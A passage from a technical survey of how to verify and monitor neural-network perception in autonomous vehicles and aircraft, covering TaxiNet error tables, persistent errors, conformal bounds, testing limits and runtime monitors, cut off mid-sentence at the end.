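The entry 0.675 is an estimate, and a different set of 7,035 images would have given a slightly different value. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also used FACT, a tool that calculates a confidence interval for the probability of failure from the counts. This takes much longer than calculating with fixed probabilities. PRISM took about a tenth of a second for each calculation over 29 moves, whereas FACT could not get beyond three moves within two hours.

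The empty cell in the table is a more serious problem than the rounding of the others. None of the 2,101 images with a left heading produced the report "right", so the model assigns this error zero probability and omits the transition, much like the faulty model of the car and the lorry. This error is dangerous because an aircraft already pointing left would usually turn further left and exceed the limit. Even with no cases in 2,101 independent images, the true rate could be as high as about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

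FACT can include such transitions by giving them a count of zero. Păsăreanu and colleagues compared the results with and without them in only one case, over two moves. Including them barely changed the interval but raised the computing time from 6 seconds to 141. They left these transitions out of the published intervals. They also write that TaxiNet never confuses the left of the centreline with the right, but their position table contains eight images with this error.

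### A guard that rejects some images

Păsăreanu and colleagues then added a guard, which checks each image before the controller uses the report. They ran a separate set of 5,554 images through the network and searched for patterns of activity in its last hidden layers that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such pattern, a rule that combines eight conditions on individual units, matched 755 of those images. If an image matches a rule, the system discards it and takes another. After discarding ten images in a row, the system hands over to a fail-safe, such as the pilot.

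Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass. On these, the network's average error falls from 1.19 to 1.07 metres in position and from 7.9 to 6.4 degrees in heading, and it gets the heading band right 76% of the time instead of 70%. This modest improvement in accuracy has a larger effect on safety. Over three moves, the chance of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.9% to 0.4% and the chance of turning too far from 1.7% to 0.8%. Over 29 moves, they fall to about 14% and 13%.

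A real system might abort far more often than the model predicts, because the model treats successive images as independent. Each image has a 17.9% chance of failing the check, so the modeled probability of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, and the guard seems to have almost no drawback. But if the first image fails because the taxiway is dark, the next nine show the same dark taxiway a moment later and will probably fail too.

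### Errors that last for several frames

Păsăreanu and colleagues state the assumptions that the distribution of images stays fixed over time and that the test images are independent samples from it. The Markov chain adds a third assumption, that the chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's current state and not on whether the network's last output was right.

A two-step example shows how much this can matter. A car crashes if its detector misses an obstacle in two successive frames, and the detector misses it in 10% of frames. In one version, misses are independent across frames. In the other, 80% of misses are followed by another miss, for instance because low sun blinds the camera for several frames.

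| | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Miss in any given frame | 10% | 10% |
| Miss in both frames | 1% | 8% |
| Miss in at least one frame | 19% | 12% |

The two detectors have identical confusion matrices, but the second is eight times as likely to cause a crash. If a single miss were enough for a crash, the second would be safer, because its misses cluster together. So an engineer who ignores persistence can't be sure whether the estimated crash risk is too high or too low.

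Most vehicles tolerate a few missed frames, so the risk depends heavily on whether errors persist from one frame to the next. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car whose tracking software loses an object after nine consecutive misses, and which hits a stopped car after five more. With the invented rates above, the probability of missing every frame in a given run of fourteen is one in 100 trillion if frames are independent, and about one in 180 if errors persist.

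Some evidence suggests that real detectors behave more like the second version. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) added persistence to the model inside a tracking program, which notably improved tracking with all three detectors tested. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise states, as an expectation rather than a measurement, that a system that overestimates a distance in one frame will tend to do so in the next.

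The model can include how long errors persist, but this has to be measured from sequences of images. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes missed detections with two numbers, the share of time the detector misses an object and the average length of a gap. Standard accuracy scores cover only the first, although losing an object for a long stretch may matter more than the average error. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) uses a similar chain in continuous time. It assumes the rates of switching between detection and failure are known, although they may vary with weather, traffic and light.

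*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* uses a more general solution, a chain whose states each pair a true state with an estimate, so that the next estimate can depend on the last one. The table then needs a row for every pair, and many more images to fill it. *The missing link* (2021), on safety arguments for perception, keeps the frame-by-frame measurements and requires an explicit formula that links them to the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula may differ between driving conditions.

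### Separate tables for light and dark

Some errors persist because their cause, such as poor lighting, persists. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* accounts for lighting by splitting the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network gets the heading band right for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is in the centre band and pointing straight, the network's most common report in the dark is that it points left (621 images, against 499 correct reports). In bright light, the corresponding counts are 44 and 964.

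The researchers built a table for each condition, this time for position and heading jointly. They defined a scenario as 20 steps in one kind of light and calculated the chance of failure over two scenarios in a row. They assumed the aircraft starts on the line and pointing straight with at least 90% probability, and the figures are for the worst start this assumption allows.

| Light | Chance of failure |
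|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| one pooled table | 30.7% |

The pooled model picks the lighting at random at every step, as if it could change between one frame and the next. Its answer is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one.

To combine scenarios, the researchers first compute two things for each starting state s: the probability b(s) of failing during the scenario, and the probability A(s, s′) of getting through it and ending in s′. The chance of failing during two scenarios is then

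b₁(s) + Σ A₁(s, s′) b₂(s′),

summed over all s′. In their small example, an aircraft in the first of two states fails with probability 0.2, survives in the same state with probability 0.6, and survives in the second state, where the risk of failure is 0.1, with probability 0.2. If the scenario occurs twice, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, after which any sequence of light and dark takes almost no extra time.

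They also prove a rule for unpredictable sequences of scenarios. Suppose a condition on the aircraft's probable position holds again after every scenario the aircraft survives, and each scenario that starts under this condition fails with probability at most ε. Then the probability of a failure within k scenarios, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, which limits the probability of failure over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For any mixture of light and dark, the ε they found is 0.306, and the bound reaches 52% after two scenarios.

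The second case study is a simulated model race car that senses the track with lidar. Its worst-case chance of failure is 33.8% over four left-hand bends and 6.9% over four right-hand bends. A designer might therefore allow it on a clockwise circuit but not on an anticlockwise one. The researchers advise taking the absolute numbers "with a grain of salt", because both models are highly simplified.

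Within each scenario, the errors still depend only on the current state. Separate tables account only for the persistent causes someone chose to separate, such as darkness, and miss others, such as skid marks. Each split also leaves fewer images per table.

### Deliberately pessimistic tables

A table has a further weakness, which more images do not cure. Each row covers a whole band of states, and the error rate may change within the band. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, allow for this as well as for the limited amount of data. Their example is a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle once a network detects it. They build the table in three steps:

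1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a confidence interval for the detection probability. To be 95% confident that all of 20 intervals are right, each one needs a confidence of 99.75%.
3. Fit a smooth curve of detection probability against distance, and widen each interval in both directions by the amount that the curve changes across the bin.

One test uses a made-up detector that sees the obstacle 62% of the time at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres. Suppose the data for the bin between these distances give an interval from 46% to 54%. This interval estimates the average detection rate over the bin, but it misses the true rates at both ends. The rate changes by about 24 percentage points across the bin, so widening the interval by that amount on each side gives a range of about 22% to 78%, which contains every true rate in the bin. Smaller bins need less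 widening but contain fewer images, which makes the original interval wider.

The model checker then finds the lowest and highest probabilities of safety that the car could have with detection probabilities within these intervals. Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, with the chosen confidence, the true probability of safety lies between these two values, provided that the fitted curve changes at least as much across each bin as the true detection probability does. They say that this assumption largely held in their case studies.

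For a more realistic test, they used the YOLO11 network in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. They built the tables from 181,000 images, collected over 500 approaches at a constant 6 metres per second. They then ran 500 approaches with automatic braking, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The widened tables gave a range that contained the true rate for every bin width. The tables without widening did so only for small bins, and tables of plain estimates, as in the TaxiNet study, never did.

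This is good evidence that plain estimates can mislead, since the failure was not confined to a badly chosen bin width. It is weaker evidence that the pessimistic tables are always pessimistic enough. Each of the 500 approaches supplied about 360 images, and the confidence intervals are calculated as if all the images were independent. If misses last for several frames, the intervals should be wider.

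The intervals cover some persistence of errors in the closed loop, because the model checker can choose the worst value at every step. If a bin allows a miss rate of up to 30%, the result covers a detector that misses 30% of the time after a miss, but not one that misses 80% of the time.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) puts intervals on the whole table of how often the network gives each report in each state, and includes TaxiNet among its four test cases. The paper points out an advantage of listing errors separately for each state. A new controller may take the aircraft to the edge of the taxiway more often, which changes the network's overall accuracy but not its error rate in any given state. This is only roughly true when the states are bands several metres wide, since the aircraft may also spend its time in a different part of a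 band. A change in the light alters the rates themselves, and the intervals protect against this only if the new rates still lie inside them.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the same kind of table for networks that output a set of possible states, so the table gives a probability for each set.

### What has happened to the word "sound"

The claim that TaxiNet reports a straight heading as left 30.4% of the time is about a frequency, so a single image cannot refute it the way one counterexample refutes a rule for signs. The claim may be slightly wrong in either direction. A failure probability calculated from plain estimates may therefore be too low as easily as too high, whereas an over-approximation errs only on the side of caution.

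Researchers still use the word "soundness", but with several different meanings. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that confidence intervals "strengthen the soundness of the analysis", which treats soundness as a matter of degree. Cleaveland and colleagues call their models "conservative", which is closer to the original meaning because it again specifies the direction of the error. But the guarantee now holds with a stated confidence, which the next section defines.

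The rules for combining light and dark scenarios are proven sound in the classical sense, but their results depend on the tables being correct. For the race car, the rules give a failure probability of exactly zero on straight track, from a suitable start and over any number of consecutive straight segments. That result relies on a table built from 1,000 simulated readings per state. If a dangerous report occurred once in 10,000 readings in some state, 1,000 readings would miss it about nine times out of ten, and the proved probability of failure would then still be zero.

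## Statistical soundness and the conditions it depends on

A safety figure calculated from a table of estimated error rates may be too high. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, by Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin, builds this doubt into the definition of soundness. The surroundings vary at random, so the real system has a probability distribution over its runs. Peper and colleagues divide the true and estimated states into grid cells and describe each run by the cells it passes through. Call the true distribution of these abstract runs D. The abstract model gives ranges of probabilities rather than single numbers, so it allows a whole set of distributions, K. The model is

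- sound if D ∈ K;
- statistically sound with confidence 1 − δ if Pr(D ∈ K) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition is an inclusion like the one for signs, but with distributions instead of integers. The probability in the second condition is over the collection of the data. D is fixed, but collecting the data again would give different counts and therefore a different K. If a hundred teams each built a model with 95% confidence, we would expect at least 95 of the models to contain D, but no team could tell whether its own model did.

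### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Suppose a network gives a particular wrong report for 20 of 200 images from one cell. The estimated probability of that report is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 15%. An interval Markov decision process uses this interval instead of the single estimate.

The model also leaves some choices open. A vehicle at the front of a cell may cross into the next one, while a vehicle at the back stays where it is. The model records only the cell, so it allows both steps without giving either a probability. As with the pessimistic tables for the braking car, the model checker assumes the worst values within the intervals, and it also resolves every open choice in the worst way. The resulting safety figure holds for every distribution in K.

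K contains D only if all the intervals are right at once. The algorithm that Peper and colleagues print divides δ among the possible reports within a cell, but not among the cells, so strictly the 95% confidence applies to one cell at a time. One of their experiments has 576 cells, and 95% confidence in the whole model would require about 99.991% confidence in each cell, and therefore wider intervals. The type of interval they use is cautious, so the models may be better than this suggests.

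### A guarantee inside a guarantee

In that experiment, a simulated agent starts in the corner of a square 12 units wide. It must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in 100 steps, without hitting the barriers along two of the sides. The agent knows its own position but receives a noisy estimate of the waypoint's. The noise is artificial, and the experiment uses no images. From 200 estimates per cell, Peper and colleagues built a model with about 16,000 transitions. The model checker's result for an agent starting at (0, 0) is

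Pr over data [ Pr over runs (the agent succeeds) ≥ 0.69 ] ≥ 0.95.

The inner probability is taken over runs, and the outer one over the data used to build the model. Their product, 0.66, is a valid lower bound on the chance that a newly built model's next run succeeds. But it doesn't show how the risk is distributed. If the data happened to be unrepresentative, the 69% figure may be wrong for every run of every vehicle that relies on the model.

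The guarantee is also loose. In four test sets of 1,000 runs each under the same conditions, every run succeeded. Much of the gap between the guaranteed and observed success rates comes from the grid. In a separate comparison, one agent's guaranteed success rate was 3.6% with cells 1 unit wide and 69.5% with cells 0.75 units wide.

The second experiment does use images. An underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb the hill on the right. A network estimates the car's position from a noisy picture, and the controller receives the true speed. Peper and colleagues report a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps, but that figure is for starting states such as position 0.2 at the car's maximum speed of 0.07 per step, which is about four steps from the goal at 0.45. They give no figure for a start at the bottom of the valley. They also say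 that the method has difficulty with nonlinear motion because the models become either too conservative or too large.

### Moving to a new environment

The guarantee so far covers only the conditions in which the data were collected. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data and calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. They use a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible error rates as equally likely and then updates on the new counts.

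If the report with an interval from 6% to 15% again occurs in 20 of 200 images from the new environment, the probability that its true rate there lies in the interval is about 96%. With 30 occurrences, the probability falls to just under 50%, and with 50 it is almost zero. The guarantee again has two layers. The model checker calculates a level of safety, and the posterior probability is the confidence that the system is at least that safe in the new environment.

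In the waypoint experiment, the confidence was between 65% and 78% for the four unchanged environments and 0.0000 for ten environments where the waypoint estimate was off by 2.45 to 3 units. These severe shifts reduced the success rate to between 2.5% and 50.5%. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not conclusively label them as inside or outside the model. The test therefore shows that the method recognises large changes, but an engineer would probably need more help with small ones.

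The reported confidences are medians over the cells. With a median of 78%, almost half the cells could lie far outside their intervals, and those could be the cells where the agent crashes. Peper and colleagues prefer the median because cells with little data make the minimum very low, but they state their theorem only for the worst-case version. Even the minimum overstates the overall confidence, since every cell has to fit at once. If ten cells each fit independently with 90% probability, the probability that all ten fit is only 35%.

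### Error bounds from held-out images

A controller may need only a bound on the network's error, and conformal prediction provides one by a much simpler method. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Engineers set aside n images with known true positions that were not used in training. They measure the size of the network's error on each image and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − δ, the bound q is the error at place ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ in the list.

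With 19 held-out images and a target of 95%, q is the error in place 19, the largest. If a new image and the 19 held-out images all come independently from the same source, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so it stays within q with 95% probability. The argument needs only that every ordering of the 20 errors is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability.

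The argument does not depend on how the network works. A poor network has large errors and so gets a large q. The system can then report the set of all positions within q of the network's estimate. The report for a pedestrian hidden behind a van is also a set of positions, but that set always contains the true position, while this one contains it with a stated probability.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of held-out images as well as over new images. If a set of 19 happens to contain no large errors, q will be too small, and about one set in seven gives a bound whose true coverage is below 90%. With 1,000 held-out images and a target of 90%, the true coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

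### From one image to a whole run

A vehicle needs a bound that holds throughout a run, and successive errors are rarely independent. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each run as one example. It divides the track of the car in the valley into regions and records the largest error in each region during each run. Errors within a run can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are independent. The method can therefore handle misses that last for several frames, but it requires many complete runs.

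The method bounds each region separately because blurred pictures cause much larger errors in some places than in others, and a single bound would have to allow for the worst place everywhere. With seven regions, the method divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by seven, so each bound must hold for about 99.3% of runs. With 1,500 runs, each bound is the 1,491st smallest of the recorded errors. A verifier then computes every position the car could reach if the errors stay within these bounds, and the result holds for the whole run with 95% probability.

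With region-based bounds, the widest set of possible positions at any step was 0.115, on a track 1.8 units long. With time-based bounds, it was 0.225. A follow-up by Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, reduced the time-based figure to 0.177 by using more data to tune those bounds. The region-based bounds also took 256 hours to verify, compared with 48 for the time-based ones. For a model racing car with lidar, the two methods gave almost the same total area, 2.456 and 2.469 square metres, though the region-based bounds proved that the car stays about a centimetre farther from the walls.

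Geng and colleagues also counted how many of 2,000 further runs stayed within the bounds. The share was between 94.7% and 96.1% for the car in the valley, depending on the regions, and at least 96.6% for the racing car. The small shortfalls below 95% are within the expected random variation.

### A shield that uses sets of states

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses conformal prediction to restrict what a controller may do. A shield lists the actions that are safe enough in each state. The network outputs a set of possible states, and the shield permits an action only if it is listed for every state in the set. If the set contains "left of the line" and "on the line", a left turn must be safe enough in both.

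The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway. They set the coverage to 95%, 99% or 99.5% and calculated the outcome over up to 30 steps. Higher coverage made the robot leave the taxiway less often, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was acceptable for every state in the set. At 95% coverage, it completed more runs than a robot with an ordinary shield and single-state reports, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

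The coverage applies to a single image. If each set were right with 95% probability, independently of the others, all 30 sets would be right in 21% of runs. With 99.5% coverage, that would rise to 86%.

Using the shield can also invalidate the 95% guarantee, because it changes the mix of images the robot sees. The held-out images come from a robot that chooses its actions at random, without a shield, whereas a shielded robot visits different positions. The researchers therefore leave even a guarantee for single steps to future work. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded robot, recalculating the sets and repeating the process, though each new shield changes the robot's behaviour again.

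### What 95% coverage leaves open

If 5% of the images are from night-time, and the error bound holds for every day image and fails for every night image, then its coverage is exactly the guaranteed 95%. But the bound gives no protection to a passenger who travels only at night. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example with the same structure, in which the prediction sets are always right for a group that makes up 90% of the population and always wrong for the other 10%.

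Engineers can correct this by calculating a separate bound from night images alone. The night bound will be larger, and it will hold for 95% of night images. But it may fail on every wet night, and a bound for wet nights may fail whenever there is glare from oncoming headlights. As with the separate tables for light and dark, someone has to think of each condition and collect enough images of it. A 95% bound needs at least 19 images per group, and far more to be reliable.

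*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual image and still give useful prediction sets without assumptions about the data. The theorem applies to inputs that never repeat exactly, which is practically true of camera images. Suppose a method guarantees 95% coverage at every input, whatever the source of the data. Then, for any input, its prediction set must include any given answer, even an absurd one, with at least 95% probability. When the answer is a number such as a distance, the set has infinite length at least 95% of the time.

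The proof compares the real world with a second one that differs only at a single input x, where the true answer is some absurd value y. If x is rare enough, the data will almost certainly look the same in both worlds. The method's output at x must include y in the second world, and since the data don't distinguish the two worlds, it must include y in the real one too. Better data collection does not avoid this, so an engineer has to assume something, for instance that similar images have similar errors. For camera images, it is hard to say what "similar" should mean.

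### Three billion trials

A designer who wants accidents to be extremely rare might aim for bounds that almost never fail. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on p, which is very close to 3/n.

The TaxiNet test set has 11,108 images. Even if the images were independent and the network had made no errors on them, they would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 2.7 in 10,000. At ten images a second, a failure rate at that bound would mean about one failure every six minutes. If the images came in groups of a hundred near-identical frames, there would be only about 111 independent trials, and the bound would rise to about 2.7%.

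| Faultless independent trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 11,108 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

At ten images a second, three billion images take nine and a half years of continuous operation. If a trial is an hour of driving or flying, three billion trials take about 340,000 years. A single failure during the trials raises the number required to about 4.7 billion.

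Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They concluded that statistical testing cannot show that such systems meet their required failure rates, and that fault-tolerant designs do not avoid the problem.

Engineers rarely start from ignorance, and their prior knowledge can lower the limit. In a simple Bayesian calculation, it counts as b extra faultless trials, and the limit becomes roughly 3/(b + n). This is reasonable for an altimeter, which has well-understood physics and a long service record. But to bring the limit down to one failure in a billion with 11,108 images, prior knowledge would have to count as almost three billion faultless trials. It is unclear what knowledge about a network could justify that number.

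Redundant sensors reduce the testing only if the engineers can argue, without testing it directly, that the sensors fail independently. They might cite the different physics of light and radio waves, for example. Suppose an accident requires a camera and a radar to fail together, and the target is one accident in a billion trials. If the sensors fail independently, each may fail once in 31,600 trials, and about 95,000 faultless trials would support that rate for each. But heavy snow might affect both, so the engineers also have to show that the radar is just as reliable when the camera has failed. To test this directly, they need about 95,000 camera failures during which the radar works. At one camera failure in 31,600 trials, that takes three billion trials. Butler and Finelli raised the same difficulty about separately written versions of a program.

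Data from vehicles in service can reach the necessary scale. A million cars that each drive for an hour a day accumulate three billion hours in a little over eight years. By then, the public has already taken the risk that the data were meant to measure. The hours also apply only to the software that was running, so developers can't simply carry them over to a retrained network. Errors that don't end in a crash are counted only if someone notices them.

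These replies make the strongest case for combining tests with proof. If a proof shows that a vehicle tolerates any single wrong report, the tests have to show only that long sequences of errors are rare, not that single errors are one-in-a-billion events. That is easier to show if errors are nearly independent, but may not be if they persist.

### When the future differs from the data

All these figures depend on the assumption that future images come from the same source as the held-out ones. A difference between the two sources is called distribution shift. In the example with night images, suppose the engineers collected their data in summer, when 5% of driving was at night, and the share rises to 50% in winter. Coverage then falls from 95% to 50%, even though the network, the bound and the roads are the same.

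If only the mix of conditions changes, and the engineers know the new mix, they can give the night images more weight when they calculate the bound. Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter to these weighted methods. Weighting cannot help with conditions that are missing from the data, because there are no images of them to weight.

Waite and colleagues trained their network on pictures with varying contrast and then ran the car with blurred pictures, to show that the method can handle unfamiliar noise. It can, because the calibration runs, which were used to calculate the bounds, were blurred too. The experiment therefore covers a shift between training and calibration, but not a shift between calibration and use, such as a camera that becomes more blurred after the engineers have fixed the bounds. They also assume that the same controller drives the car throughout, and leave changes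 of controller and the step from simulation to a real vehicle to future work.

Some of the assumptions behind a statistical guarantee are open to testing, at least in part:

| Assumption | How data can test it | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| The bound has the stated coverage | count violations in a second held-out set | conditions too rare to appear in either set |
| Runs are independent | compare errors across days, sites and cameras | a cause common to all the data, such as one faulty batch of lenses |
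| Error rates are steady within a cell | collect more images in smaller cells | sudden changes between the sampled positions |
| The true positions are correct | survey a sample again with another instrument | errors that both instruments share |
| Future conditions match past ones | compare new data with old as they arrive | conditions that have not occurred yet |

More data and care can narrow the gaps in the first four rows, but the last assumption concerns images that nobody has taken. A thousand more images from July improve the estimate of the July error rate, but they do not show how the network will behave in January. Engineers can argue that January will be similar, perhaps because the airport has no snow, but that argument depends on knowledge of the climate and of what affects the network.

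The validation step of Peper and colleagues helps when engineers can visit a new location before the system is used there. They can take the aircraft to a second airport, collect images with surveyed positions and check whether the error rates fit the old model. The result applies to the conditions during the visit. If a contractor repaints the centreline a week later, the engineers have to find out about the change and then collect the images again.

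## Checking perception while the system runs

An aircraft that checks its own perception outputs might detect a repainted centreline on its first run, before any engineer knows about the change. The check only has to determine whether the controller can rely on h(x) for the current image x and, if not, what the vehicle can safely do instead. It doesn't have to establish that the network is sound for every state.

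A moving vehicle can't directly check its perception against a perception contract, because finding the permitted reports M(s) requires the true state s, which the vehicle doesn't know. A runtime monitor, which checks for faults during operation and triggers a response, therefore has to rely on indirect signs of error. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the signs researchers have tried. According to the survey, traditional monitors check the system's decisions and often use its state estimate without checking it.

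### Unfamiliar images

Many monitors test whether an image resembles the training data. Some raise an alarm when an autoencoder reconstructs the image badly. Others record which units in the network's hidden layers respond to the training images and raise an alarm when a new pattern appears. The monitors that need the least computation check for low confidence in the network's output, but networks are often confident when they are wrong.

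An unfamiliar image does not always lead to an error, and a familiar one sometimes does. A detector trained in summer may recognise a pedestrian in a winter coat but miss one in ordinary summer conditions. Ferreira and colleagues therefore want researchers to judge monitors by how many of the network's actual errors they catch. Judged that way, most monitors that flag unfamiliar images missed many errors and raised many false alarms in an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers.

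False alarms are a serious problem because correct reports greatly outnumber wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network is wrong on one image in 1,000, and that a monitor catches 95% of the errors but raises a false alarm on 1% of the correct reports. Out of 100,000 images, 100 produce errors, and the monitor misses five of them. But it raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine alarms in ten are false. At ten images a second, a car that braked at every alarm would brake unnecessarily about every ten seconds. The designer can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more errors.

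### Comparing frames and sensors

Other monitors use facts about the world that hold regardless of the training data. Cars do not vanish and reappear several times a second, so a detector that reports them doing so must be wrong in some frames. This check catches brief errors but not persistent ones, such as missing a pedestrian in every frame, because the detector's output is then consistent.

A second sensor can catch some persistent errors. If a lidar measures a solid surface 20 metres ahead and the camera network classifies the road as empty, at least one of them is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues point out that this comparison works only for geometric questions. A lidar can confirm that something is there, but it can't detect whether a traffic light is red.

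| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | water drops, sensor defects, unusual light | new kinds of object, errors on ordinary images |
| Resemblance to training data | scenes unlike the training data | errors on familiar-looking scenes |
| Consistency over time | flickering objects, sudden jumps | errors that persist |
| Agreement between networks | errors that only some of them make | errors they share |
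| Agreement with another sensor | missing or misplaced objects | wrong labels, conditions that affect both sensors |

Because the checks miss different things, combining them makes sense. The survey describes an aircraft taxiing system by Cofer and colleagues that has four monitors. On their experimental data, the system prevented every case in which the network would have taken the aircraft off the runway. Ferreira and colleagues say that choosing a good combination is still difficult, and that current research does not allow definitive conclusions about how well the individual methods work.

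### Working back from a report

A monitor can also compute which true states might have produced a report, which tells the controller more than an alarm does. For a contract M and a report y, these states form the set

M⁻¹(y) = {s : y ∈ M(s)}.

Suppose a car is following another in fog, its perception network always reports a gap between 0.8 and 1.5 times the true gap, and it must brake when the true gap is 25 metres or less. If the network reports 30 metres, the true gap is between 30/1.5 = 20 metres and 30/0.8 = 37.5 metres. A controller that treats the reported gap as the true gap doesn't brake, although the true gap may be only 20 metres, while one that acts on the shortest possible gap brakes, which is unnecessary if the true gap is 37.5 metres.

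Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, train a small network to produce such a set directly. Their drone has to land on a pad whose position it estimates by camera. From the estimate and the drone's own state, the network computes an ellipsoid that should contain the pad. Training penalises both ellipsoids that leave the pad out and large ellipsoids, because one the size of the room would always contain the pad but wouldn't help the drone land.

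The drone must switch off its motors within 5 centimetres of the pad's position along each horizontal axis. If the ellipsoid is at most 10 centimetres wide along each axis, the drone lands at its centre, which is within this tolerance as long as the ellipsoid contains the pad. If the ellipsoid is larger, the drone flies to its near edge and measures again. All ten test landings succeeded. When the researchers replaced the learned ellipsoids with tiny ones around the camera's estimate, so that the drone always relied on its first measurement, nine of ten landings failed.

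This test used a real drone, but it provides little evidence about learned perception, because the camera software reads a printed marker without a neural network and most of the error came from a delay between the camera and the system that tracked the drone. Under the training conditions, the ellipsoid missed the pad in 0.19% of measurements. This rose to 11.05% when Sun and colleagues delayed the camera images further. The method includes no check that would have detected that the ellipsoids had become less reliable.

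Miao and colleagues apply the inversion to networks that detect lanes and the car ahead. Their correction finds the riskiest state in M⁻¹(y) that also lies in the safe set R, and gives the controller the report that would be correct for that state. They simulated 54 combinations of track, weather and controller. Without correction, the 45 with fog or rain were unsafe and the nine in clear weather were safe. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe. With the correction, trips took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception.

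Miao and colleagues learned the inverse from 5,000 pairs of states and reports, and on test data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time. They attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases where it did not, but the choice of controller seems to matter too. One of the three controllers was involved in nine of the 12 failures, while another had none on the same tracks in the same weather. Perhaps the controller with no failures kept the car in states where the inverse was more reliable, or left more room for error.

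Their safety theorem assumes that the inferred set contains the true state, and that any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps every less risky state safe. The second assumption is reasonable for braking behind another car, because braking hard enough for a gap of 20 metres is also enough for a gap of 37.5 metres. It can fail when there is danger on both sides. For example, the vehicle discussed earlier corrects half its offset and must stay within 1 metre of the line. If its true offset could be anywhere from −0.9 to 0.8 metres, the riskiest state is −0.9, so the controller moves the vehicle by +0.45 metres. If the true offset was 0.8, the vehicle ends up at 1.25, outside the safe set. Not moving would have been safe in every case. Such problems need a rule like the one used by the shield described earlier, which permits only actions that are safe in every possible state.

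### The Simplex design

If the main controller can't be trusted, another can take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered this approach with the Simplex architecture. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. Nobody has to verify the complex controller. Every action the system takes is safe if the monitor approves only safe actions and the simple controller can always keep the system in a region where a safe action is still available.

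The design is still current. The runtime part of Zheng and colleagues' 2026 proposal is a Simplex layer, and they use earlier tests to decide when it should intervene.

A car that needs 40 metres to stop must start braking before the gap to a parked lorry falls below 40 metres, so the monitor needs an estimate of the gap. If that estimate comes from the same network that the main controller uses, and the network misses the lorry, the backup never takes over. A verified controller is therefore not enough, and the monitor needs its own way of detecting the lorry.

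### A lidar detector with stated limits

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses Depth Clustering, a hand-written program that finds obstacles in lidar data. The lidar has a vertical stack of lasers that sweeps round the car. For each direction, the program works upwards through the measured points and computes the slope between neighbouring ones. It marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees.

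In the central argument, the ground is flat and two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The slope is 0 degrees along the road, some angle a between the last point on the road and the first on the obstacle, and 90 degrees between the two points on the obstacle. The slope therefore changes by a and then by 90 − a degrees. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, well above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues also derive conditions for obstacles that only one beam hits, sloping or raised obstacles, hills, and errors in the measured distance.

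For the lidar in a public data set from the self-driving company Waymo, the analysis gives these limits:

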